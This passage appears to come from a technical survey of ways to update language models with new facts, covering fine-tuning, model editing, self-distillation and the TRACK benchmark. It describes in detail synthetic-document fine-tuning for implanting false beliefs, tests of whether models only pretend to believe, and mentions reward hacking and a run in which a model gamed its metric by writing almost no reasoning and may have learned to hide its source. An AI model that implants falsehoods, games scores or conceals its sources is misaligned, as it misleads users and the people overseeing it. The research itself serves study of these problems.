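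If the model at first gives "Keir" a probability of 0.02 at that point, the token adds 3.9 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.1. The probabilities at each position sum to 1, so "Rishi" has to become less likely there. But the loss has no term for what should follow "Keir Starmer holds the office of", or for the birthplace of the prime minister's wife. Those predictions may shift, because they depend on the same weights, but nothing in the training pushes them towards the right answer.

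Some learning does carry over from the training text to questions about it. Zhu and colleagues invented 1,000 people, trained a small model (Qwen 2 1.5B) on their biographies and asked it about them in new wordings. As the model got better at predicting a person's employer in the biography, it also got better at answering questions about the employer. Training on three paraphrases of each biography worked much better than training on one. However, the questions named the person and asked for the employer, which is the same order as in the biographies.

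Models often fail when a question reverses the order of a fact they were trained on, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. Training a model to predict B after "A is" doesn't train it to predict A after "B is". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that a test of reversal is fair only if the relation has a valid inverse. If the ferry company's chief executive is Ana Ruiz, then Ana Ruiz runs the ferry company. But many people were born in Cádiz, so a model that learns she was born there shouldn't always give her name when asked "Who was born in Cádiz?"

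### How LoRA limits the change

LoRA can use the same loss but restricts which numbers training can adjust. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training adjusts only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 16, each of them holds 65,536 numbers. Together that makes 131,072 trained numbers beside the 16.8 million fixed ones in W, or less than 0.8%.

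B normally starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, the operator can merge the product into W or store it separately, so that removing it undoes the update. LoRA saves a lot of memory, but it uses the same loss function, so there is no obvious reason for it to help the model infer reversals or other consequences of the new facts.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

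Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They taught Gemini 1.5 Flash made-up facts by either putting the training documents in its prompt or fine-tuning it on them. They then checked which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability to.

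One test used fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For these people, the training text always gave the name before the description. The model then saw a description and had to choose among four names. It scored near zero after fine-tuning and close to 100% when the facts were in its prompt.

A score near zero is odd, because guessing would give 25%. The training data included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose those names. So it had learned which names tend to follow a description, regardless of what the description said. If the wrong options had been names that never came after a description, it would probably have scored closer to 25%.

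Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning when the facts compared invented things, but the gap was smaller. For example, after learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use, and replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense did lower the scores for facts in the prompt.

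For syllogisms, the model had to combine two statements. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some of these conclusions follow the word patterns of the training text. Putting the facts in the prompt worked much better.

The largest test used a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their names replaced by invented words ("gruds" for dogs, "abmes" for mammals). The facts were spread over 2,200 short articles. Prompting again did better overall than fine-tuning, most clearly on reversals and syllogisms. Both methods did poorly when the training data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about it.

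Fine-tuning alone did beat chance on reversals in this hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts help the model reach the answer, as when knowing that eagles have wings helps to connect eagles with birds. But related facts can also hinder an update. After a change of government, for example, most of what a model knows about the former prime minister still supports the old answer.

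The comparison is limited to one family of models. On the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents, because longer prompts caused interference. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better than prompting on some tests, including syllogisms.

None of these facts contradicted anything the model had learned. The failure to reverse and combine trained facts therefore doesn't depend on an old belief. A correction has to overcome this weakness as well as any resistance from memory. (Feng and colleagues also test fine-tuning on TRACK, where some facts do conflict.)

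*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) makes it unlikely that the models don't know how to reverse a fact. Its models were trained from scratch on 20,000 facts and on the reversals of all but 200 of them. They could recall facts in the forward direction and could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, but they almost never reversed the remaining 200 from memory. They did very well when the relevant training document was back in the prompt, provided that some training texts had shown a fact and its reversal together. Without such texts, accuracy on the 200 reversals was about 12%.

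### Adding the inferences to the training data

Since Gemini could draw these inferences from its prompt, Lampinen and Chaudhry's team had a language model write them out before the fine-tuning. In one prompt, they gave the model a single sentence and asked it for rephrasings and reversals. The prompt included a worked example in which "trillips are taller than zax" was rewritten in several ways, including "zax are shorter than trillips". In a second prompt, they gave the model the whole training set and asked it what followed from one document when combined with the rest. They then added the results to the training data.

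This closed the gap on the celebrity test, and on the hierarchy it often beat putting the facts in the prompt. It also helped the smaller model. The prompt that used the whole training set generally worked best. Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences improved the results further, possibly because a model learns little from a repeated fact it can predict from an earlier sentence.

The method adds the reversed sentence to the training data so that the model no longer has to derive it, but this works around the weakness without removing it. Somebody must also decide in advance which consequences to include, as *Latent learning* points out, whereas with retrieval that decision can wait until a question is asked. An operator could easily add "Keir Starmer holds the office of UK Prime Minister" and a sentence about the birthplace of the prime minister's wife, but a change of government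 has far more consequences than anyone can list.

The added text can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues warn that a language model may alter facts when it paraphrases. They instead vary only the formatting, for instance by changing the spacing or putting the document in quotation marks. This is safer, but it can't produce a reversed statement. Corrections carry an additional risk, because models are bad at combining a contrary fact with what they remember, as Yamin and colleagues found. An operator should therefore check the generated consequences before training on them. (Synthetic document fine-tuning takes this approach further.)

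### Using the prompted model as a teacher

In self-distillation, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the new fact and the question, while the student's contains only the question. Training changes the student until its answers match the teacher's, after which the fact should no longer need to be in the prompt.

In the version by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the student writes an answer, and the teacher then scores every possible next token at each point in it. If P is the teacher's probability for a token and Q the student's, training reduces

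Σ P log(P / Q),

summed over the possible tokens and averaged over the answer. The sum is zero only when the two agree. Because the student writes the answers, the teacher corrects it on the mistakes it actually makes. The teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's, since a fixed teacher gave worse results and an exact copy of the current student made training unstable.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff, such as the Myanmar earthquake. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles about the disasters. Some questions were indirect, meaning they didn't refer to a particular article. One asked which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

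| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Training on the articles alone barely worked. Shenfeld and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning on questions and answers teaches specific answers without reliably teaching the facts behind them. That conclusion is too strong, because a model fine-tuned this way scored 80% on indirect questions, although self-distillation clearly did better.

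The student got 89% of the direct questions right only when the teacher's prompt included both the article and a worked answer. When the teacher saw only the article, the student got 75% right, which is lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. An operator who has only a news report should therefore write questions and answers about it first.

Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On a science task, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly stopped this.

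The disasters were new to the model, so this experiment added facts without having to replace anything the model had already learned. When a new fact contradicts what the model has learned, a teacher that doesn't use the fact in its prompt would train the student to give the old answer.

*MIXSD* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute and prepares the training answers in advance. Two copies of the original model write each answer together, one with the correct answer in its prompt and one without. At a mixing rate of 0.3, each token has a 70% chance of coming from the informed copy. Both copies continue the same text, so if the informed copy has written "Keir", the other will probably add "Starmer". If the uninformed copy supplies the first name, though, it may write "Rishi". A checker rejects wrong answers, and the system makes up to ten attempts at an example before dropping it.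 The model then trains on the finished answers with the ordinary loss.

The aim is to teach the fact in words the model would have used anyway. In ordinary training answers about made-up facts, 27% to 42% of the tokens had a probability below 0.034% under the model. Mixing at a rate of 0.3 cut that share to less than 8%. Training on fewer of these unlikely tokens should disturb the rest of the model less.

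### What the model loses

Fine-tuning on new facts can damage unrelated abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *MIXSD* measures this after teaching models 100 changed facts from MQuAKE, many of which contradict what the models had learned. The table compares its method with ordinary fine-tuning and with MEMIT, the editing method from the original MQuAKE tests. The last column gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

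| Model | Method | New facts recalled | Correct with facts in the prompt | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No update | 10% | 100% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 53% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MIXSD, rate 0.3 | 97% | 84% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MEMIT | 60% | 98% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | No update | 19% | 94% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 58% | 39.4% |
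| Qwen3-8B | MIXSD, rate 0.3 | 99% | 86% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | MEMIT | 70% | 89% | 71.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models every fact but badly damaged many of their other abilities. The 8-billion-parameter model even became much worse at answering when the facts were in its prompt, so fine-tuning a model may also make it worse at using retrieved facts. MIXSD avoided most of the damage in the larger model, but the smaller one still lost more than two thirds of its general score.

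*MIXSD* interprets the higher scores with facts in the prompt as a sign that the model can reason with its edited knowledge, but the scores don't show this because the prompt supplied the facts. The experiments don't test whether a model can use a trained fact in a multi-hop question without being given facts in the prompt.

A training method that does less damage to the model can also teach it fewer of the new facts. After one pass of training on 4,326 real factual questions, Qwen3-8B answered 16.8% of them correctly with ordinary fine-tuning and 9.0% with MIXSD.

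Training on new facts can interfere badly with a model's performance on other questions. After the smallest model had learned a larger set of made-up facts, about half its wrong answers on a general-knowledge test contained invented names from the training data. Most of the others gave no reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a milder loss of reasoning in Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model trained to reason at length. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers without reasoning made its responses 29% shorter and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%.

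Training a model on new facts can also make it forget facts it already knew. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned new facts more slowly than facts that fitted their training, and hallucinated more as they learned them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues investigated the cause of these hallucinations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

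In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 8,000 facts it already recalled reliably and 8,000 it never recalled correctly, and tested on other facts it had recalled reliably before training. Accuracy on the test facts first reached 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. There was no such decline when the training data contained only facts the model already recalled, so the new facts caused the loss.

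Their remedy is also called self-distillation, but the teacher doesn't see the new fact. They first train the model for one pass on known facts and save a copy as the teacher. They then continue training on all the facts, penalizing the model when its probabilities move away from the teacher's. This cut the loss from about 15 percentage points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before (within 1.5 points).

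The penalty works against corrections because the saved copy of the model still favors the old answer. This did little harm in this experiment, but the "unknown" facts, much like those in TRACK, mixed ones the model had no answer for with ones it answered differently. Conflicting answers the model is confident in may be harder to change this way.

Training only the attention weights also protected old facts, keeping accuracy on them at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This method is useful for changing a model's style, but the result suggests that applying LoRA only to the attention matrices may teach a model few new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks to prevent forgetting, and it did little better than ordinary fine-tuning.

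### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the damage comes from the number of new facts or from their similarity to old ones. They taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million realistic names but by no more than 4 points with random codes, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

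With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for names partly scrambled to two different degrees, and 2.1 for codes. The loss was larger when the model's internal representation of that kind of name had more closely resembled that of real cities before any fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a key (a list of numbers that represents it). Learning one fact changes the score of a possible answer about another subject by

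learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two keys.

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes the model more likely to give "Greece" as Milan's country. Learning a code does little harm because a code has little overlap with Milan. If this explanation is right, corrections about real people and places are among the riskier facts to train, because a model has usually learned many similar facts.

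Limiting how far the weights move doesn't solve the problem of forgetting. In these tests, a penalty on weight changes reduced forgetting only when it also made the new facts harder to learn. *MIXSD* likewise found that the total change in the weights hardly predicted how much ability a model lost, and that the direction of the change was a better predictor.

### Editing a single matrix

Model editing tries to avoid this damage by changing very little. ROME, one of the best-known methods, treats a matrix W in a feed-forward block as a store that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into an output that helps to produce the answer. It calculates an output v that leads to the new answer and sets

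W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys of other text, so that the edit changes the outputs for those keys as little as possible. The method is called rank-one editing because the change is a single column multiplied by a single row.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why edited models rarely reason with their new facts. The experiments used GPT-J, the model from the early MQuAKE tests. One question was which country the world's tallest building is in. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the model should answer France. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

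| Edited layers | Correct when the first fact changed | Correct when the second fact changed | Similar facts left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

A model that answers directly has to find the building in its earlier layers and the country in later ones. If an edit places the second fact, which gives the country, in an early layer, the model has already passed that layer by the time it has found the building. Edits in late layers may not work when the question is rephrased, because the key for the same subject varies more with the wording in those layers.

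He and colleagues therefore put copies of the fact in several layers. With six copies, average accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the whole gain came from questions whose second fact had changed. When the first fact had changed, as in the question about the prime minister's spouse, six copies did worse than one. The edit was so strong that the model often answered "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". The extra copies also damaged most of the similar facts and made the model's writing much more repetitive.

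Fine-tuned facts may also be stored where the model can't use them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) traces when and where a memorised fact starts to affect a model's reasoning during fine-tuning. It reports that intervening in the model's internal representations can make it use such a fact even when ordinary training doesn't. It proposes a training method that brings the representations in the layers that store a fact closer to those in the layers used to reason with it.

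## Training on synthetic documents, and whether the new belief survives questioning

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of training documents that take the new fact for granted, so nobody has to choose which inferences to add to the training data. Safety researchers use the method to study how models behave when they treat something false as true, and Anthropic also uses it to train its Claude models on the company's written principles.

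Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested training on synthetic documents with facts that contradict what a model has learned. They measured belief depth, the degree to which a new fact behaves like one from the model's original training. A deep belief affects related tasks, survives challenges and produces internal activations that resemble those for true statements.

### From one fact to 40,000 documents

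The recipe starts with an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, which settles questions that one sentence leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year on Earth still be the same length? For a change of prime minister, the account might cover the election, the new cabinet and what the previous prime minister did next. The remaining steps are:

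1. A language model lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. It proposes specific documents of each type.
3. It writes each one, at about 500 tokens, then criticises and revises it.
4. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. They fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with LoRA, using the usual next-token loss but leaving the marker out of it.

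Without the marker and the web texts, the model brings up the new fact where it doesn't belong. One model was trained on the false claim that a US advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It cited Relyvrio when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases in general. If nearly every training text concerns the same subject, mentioning that subject is always a good prediction. With the marker, the model can learn to raise the subject only after the marker and still know the fact elsewhere. The two measures reduced unwanted mentions but didn't eliminate them.

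Writing 40,000 documents per fact cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, excluding training. For plausible facts, 10,000 documents were enough to produce a high rate of belief on direct questions. Belief in implausible facts kept rising with more documents.

### Why variety matters more than paraphrase

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of texts at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, every text was a paraphrase of the original account. Training on paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse when the fact mattered only indirectly.

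The reason may be that the training loss measures how well the model predicts the words in each document. Paraphrases give the model more practice at predicting the same statements. A document about a bakery's maintenance budget also contains words that depend on how hot the ovens run, so training makes those words more likely too. A document about a new prime minister might describe his wife's visit to the town where she was born, which supplies the link that the multi-hop question needs.

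Tests of indirect use are also harder to interpret, because the account describes consequences of the fact and the documents elaborate on them. A model that states one of these consequences may be recalling it from training instead of inferring it from the fact.

Stating the fact directly and removing contradictions with the account helped a lot, but making the documents realistic did little. Replacing invented experts and institutions with well-known ones made no difference. Labelling every document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false weakened belief only in the least plausible facts. When asked, the model could identify such documents as untrustworthy, but it learned their content anyway. An operator therefore can't count on the model to disregard mistakes in the generated text.

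### Twenty-four false facts in four groups

In their main experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, sorted by plausibility, into Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. The last two columns of the table summarise the results after document training. The "strict probe" is a test, explained below, meant to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activations.

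| Group | Facts | Example | Belief under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariffs before they took effect | Mostly held | Missed all 5 |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
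| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected them |

The paper plots the rate of belief for each group but doesn't print the values, so these differences mostly have to be judged from the plots. The results for events after the model's training cutoff are also harder to interpret, because the model often favoured the false version before fine-tuning. The real events were surprising, and in most of the false versions they didn't happen.

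A change of prime minister is probably closest to the before-cutoff group, though it doesn't fit any group exactly. It is plausible but contradicts many texts from the model's training. It may have happened after the cutoff, but it differs from the after-cutoff facts, which nothing in that training contradicts.

An operator can partly predict how hard a fact will be to implant. Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer. The probability it assigned to the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

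### What the documents competed against

To compare against prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each fact. They kept the prompt that worked best when the model saw both the true and the false account and had to choose between them.

They also tested AlphaEdit, a model editing method that builds on MEMIT. AlphaEdit adds a change Δ to a weight matrix W, subject to

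ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK,

where K holds the keys that the layer produces for a large sample of other text. The edited layer therefore treats that text as before. Here the sample came from Wikipedia.

AlphaEdit did badly on nearly every test. It often implanted one part of a story without the rest, and supplying many rewordings of each statement did not help. The test suits it poorly, though. AlphaEdit replaces one object with another, such as Paris with Rome as the capital of France, so the researchers had to split each story into a list of replacements. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding enough context to identify it blurs the key that AlphaEdit uses. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a simple correction like a new name for the prime minister. (Edited models rarely reasoned with simple corrections either, as the multi-hop tests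 showed.)

### Using the fact in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested in three ways whether an implanted belief generalizes. After implanting the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and roughly estimate a bakery's equipment costs. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one.

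The best system prompt and document training both did well on all three types of question, though less well on egregious facts. A prompt was therefore enough to get the model to use a fact in related work, without any training. This is consistent with the earlier prompting experiments, where models accepted supplied facts at high rates.

However, "use" has a looser meaning here than in a multi-hop question. One model had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to Fibonacci numbers. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of certain finance degrees, it cited this supposed discovery as a reason for their growth, but then multiplied the number of programmes by enrolment and fees, none of which it derived from the discovery. Mentioning a fact where it is relevant is weaker evidence of propagation than reaching an answer that depends on it. The scoring also left out ambiguous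 replies, so the results don't show how often a model avoided taking either side.

### Arguments and evidence against the belief

The difference between prompting and document training appeared when someone challenged the model. In one test, the instructions said that the model had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model with the Kansas system prompt then correctly said that voters had defeated the amendment. The document-trained model still said that the amendment had passed, 52% to 48%.

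In other tests, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or defend its answer over four turns against another language model. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept the belief, and some tried to persuade their opponent, while prompted models often gave it up. If an operator uses a prompt to supply a new fact that is true, a doubtful user could therefore talk the model back into its outdated answer.

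Egregious facts were the exception. A document-trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Adding a system prompt slightly strengthened some of the more plausible beliefs but considerably weakened belief in egregious facts.

Models trained on synthetic documents hold implanted beliefs better against arguments than against contrary evidence. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent argues that such a narrow result could not have had immediate legal effects, but doesn't give the real result. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. A search result with the false account had a similarly strong effect on the untrained model, so the drop seems to reflect how strongly search results influence models in general. A model trained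 on documents that correct an outdated fact could therefore still revert to the old version after finding an outdated article online.

Document-trained models might only be pretending to believe the false facts. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that a false fact was true. It did so on ordinary questions, but when a wrong answer could have caused real harm, it dropped the pretence far more often than document-trained models dropped their subtle and before-cutoff beliefs. This is good evidence against simple role-play, though it can't rule out subtler forms. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that finding out whether document training has implanted a belief is essentially the same problem as finding out whether a model holds any other belief, with the same doubts about role-play and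 context.

### Telling implanted facts from true ones

The tests of internal representation use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 general-knowledge statements and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, it usually labelled the false version true and the true version false, except for egregious facts. Since prompted models passed this test but then abandoned the false facts when challenged, passing it is weak evidence that a model holds a belief firmly.

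The stricter probe was trained directly on implanted facts. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false and 20 true facts, and added 20 facts they had not implanted to the probe's data. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could learn to recognise material from synthetic documents instead of falsehood. When the researchers left them out, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff falsehoods.

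A successful detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than web text did, and the probe relied partly on a related signal of what is normal. The probe's failures on the most plausible facts are more informative, because even a classifier trained to separate such facts from true statements could not do so.

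Passing these tests does not guarantee that a new belief will have the intended practical effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. It reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect a model against the broader misbehaviour that can follow from learning to reward hack.

### One model for any fact in the prompt

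Training on synthetic documents requires new documents and a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained a single model to believe whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt.

Each training example puts a fact in the tag and follows it with a document that assumes the fact is true. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to write as if the tagged fact were part of its own knowledge. The main version of Qwen3-8B was trained on about 1,000 facts, with several hundred documents for most of them. The training data also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, to stop the model from changing its answers when it shouldn't. After training, the user can introduce a new fact just by editing the prompt.

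The more facts the model was trained on, the better it used facts that were not in its training. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

The first jump may be overstated. Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. An appendix gives a rate of about 0.54 at 100 facts by that definition, so the 0.65 may include replies that mention the prompt. In another test, the original model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of replies, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8%.

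These unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the rate without naming the prompt rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to 0.6 after training on 4,000.

On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the tagged model came close to models that were each trained on documents about one fact. It did worse on practical tasks, where it mentioned the prompt far more often, and on events after the cutoff. Such events are among the easiest facts to implant with ordinary document training, but the tagged model has no memory of them and tends to attribute them to the prompt.

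The tagged model's beliefs were also weaker when users pushed back. In this test, a user asks about the fact, replies that reliable sources contradict it, and then claims to have checked authoritative references. On one set of 80 facts, the tagged model kept the fact through both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded using the fact without mentioning the prompt raised the tagged model's rate to 55%. Models trained on one fact each did even better on the main test set.

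The tagged model had one advantage over the models trained on one fact each. Training on confident documents about things that don't exist can make a model treat other invented things as real, and this happened less with the tagged model. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether entities such as the "city of Brennmark" were real or fictional. On average, the original model gave these entities a 0.8% probability of being real, compared with 11.6% for the tagged model and 34.3% for the models trained on one fact each. Neither kind of training noticeably lowered scores on three general ability tests, whereas the ordinary fine-tuning on changed facts in the previous section did.

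### Looking for "false" inside the model

A model that has learned not to mention its prompt may still treat the fact as false internally. To look for this, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into words. If h is the running total for a token at some layer, the lens calculates

word scores = U × norm(J × h).

J is a fitted matrix that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the last layer. "Norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer, and U is the comparison with the vocabulary that follows. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table shows the average count at each layer just after the model had processed the fact.

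| Model | Fact in the tag | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Tagged model | True | 0.010 |
| Tagged model | False | 0.013 |

False facts triggered words for falsehood in the original model, while true facts almost never did. This difference nearly disappeared in the tagged model. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, which suggests that the change wasn't caused by reading trained models with a lens fitted to the original.

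The lens has other limits. When the researchers put a different set of false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Training had therefore reduced this signal for false statements in general, as well as for those in the tag. A low count could mean that the model believes the fact, or that it has stopped assessing whether text in its prompt is true. Before reinforcement learning, the count also didn't predict which facts the tagged model would keep under push-back. Afterwards, the model gave up facts with higher counts more often.

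### Whether the model should name its source

Sutradhar and Roger count a reply as a failure if "the provided facts state that..." appears anywhere in it, including in the reasoning. This suits their purpose, because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. But someone correcting outdated information may want the model to cite the supplied facts. A reply that names Starmer as prime minister and attributes this to the supplied facts is correct, and the reader can see where to check it.

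A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact in about 90% of replies, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in no more than 20%. By the researchers' standard, the model was mostly following the tag rather than believing the fact. The same model works well for an operator who wants correct answers with a visible source.

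Rewarding a model for not mentioning its source also makes the measure easier to game. In one failed training run, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left little room to mention the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have taught the model to hide its source without strengthening its belief. An operator can avoid this problem by reporting separately how often the model uses the new fact, how often it mentions the prompt and how often it stands by the fact when a user objects.

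## The three routes compared on the same questions

Most experiments so far test one way of updating a model at a time, each with its own facts, models and scoring, so the methods are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues used TRACK to test appending, fine-tuning and retrieval on the same 1,500 questions. Appending greatly improved some models' answers to general-knowledge questions. In nearly every other case, no method clearly helped.

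### Where the questions come from

Each of the 500 WIKI questions follows a chain of two to six Wikidata facts, with 80 to 120 chains of each length. No person or place appears twice in a chain, and every relation has a single listed answer. A template nests the relations into one question, such as where the spouse of a country's head of state was born, and the last item in the chain is the answer.

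The CODE questions come from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks. A script listed the calls to outside libraries in each reference solution, and a language model turned the official documentation for each call into a one-sentence fact. For MATH, Feng and colleagues used PRM800K, a collection of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. A language model split each solution into facts. Some are general rules, such as multiplying by 100 to convert dollars to cents, and others are results that apply only to one problem.

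Two language models checked 50 questions from each part and judged that, on average, 88% of the questions listed only facts needed for the solution. On the rest, a model could lose credit for a correct solution because it didn't use every listed fact.

### What each method adds

In the setting compared here, a model gets help only with the facts that probing had marked as unknown to it for that question, so there are no distractors. (The project's website describes this as one relevant fact, but the paper supplies all of a question's missing facts.)

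- The closed-book baseline is the question alone.
- Appending puts the missing facts after the question.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on the missing facts for four passes, using LoRA with rank 16 on the attention matrices. The model then answers closed-book.
- MeLLo, the retrieval method, keeps the missing facts in a store and works through subquestions. The model then reasons from the list of subquestions and answers.

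All four ask for step-by-step reasoning and include one worked example. Feng and colleagues did not run fine-tuning or MeLLo on the GPT models.

### A right answer from a wrong premise

TRACK gives each reply three scores. Answer Pass requires a correct final answer. Full Knowledge Entailment requires the reasoning to contain or imply every atomic fact on the question's list, including those the model already knew. Holistic Pass requires both.

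Suppose a model is asked where the chief executive of the invented ferry company was born. The answer depends on two facts, that Ana Ruiz runs the company and that she was born in Cádiz. Her predecessor, Peter Lund, also comes from Cádiz.

| Reasoning | Final answer | Answer Pass | Full Knowledge Entailment | Holistic Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz runs the company. She was born in Cádiz. | Cádiz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
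| Lund runs the company. He was born in Cádiz. | Cádiz | Yes | No | No |
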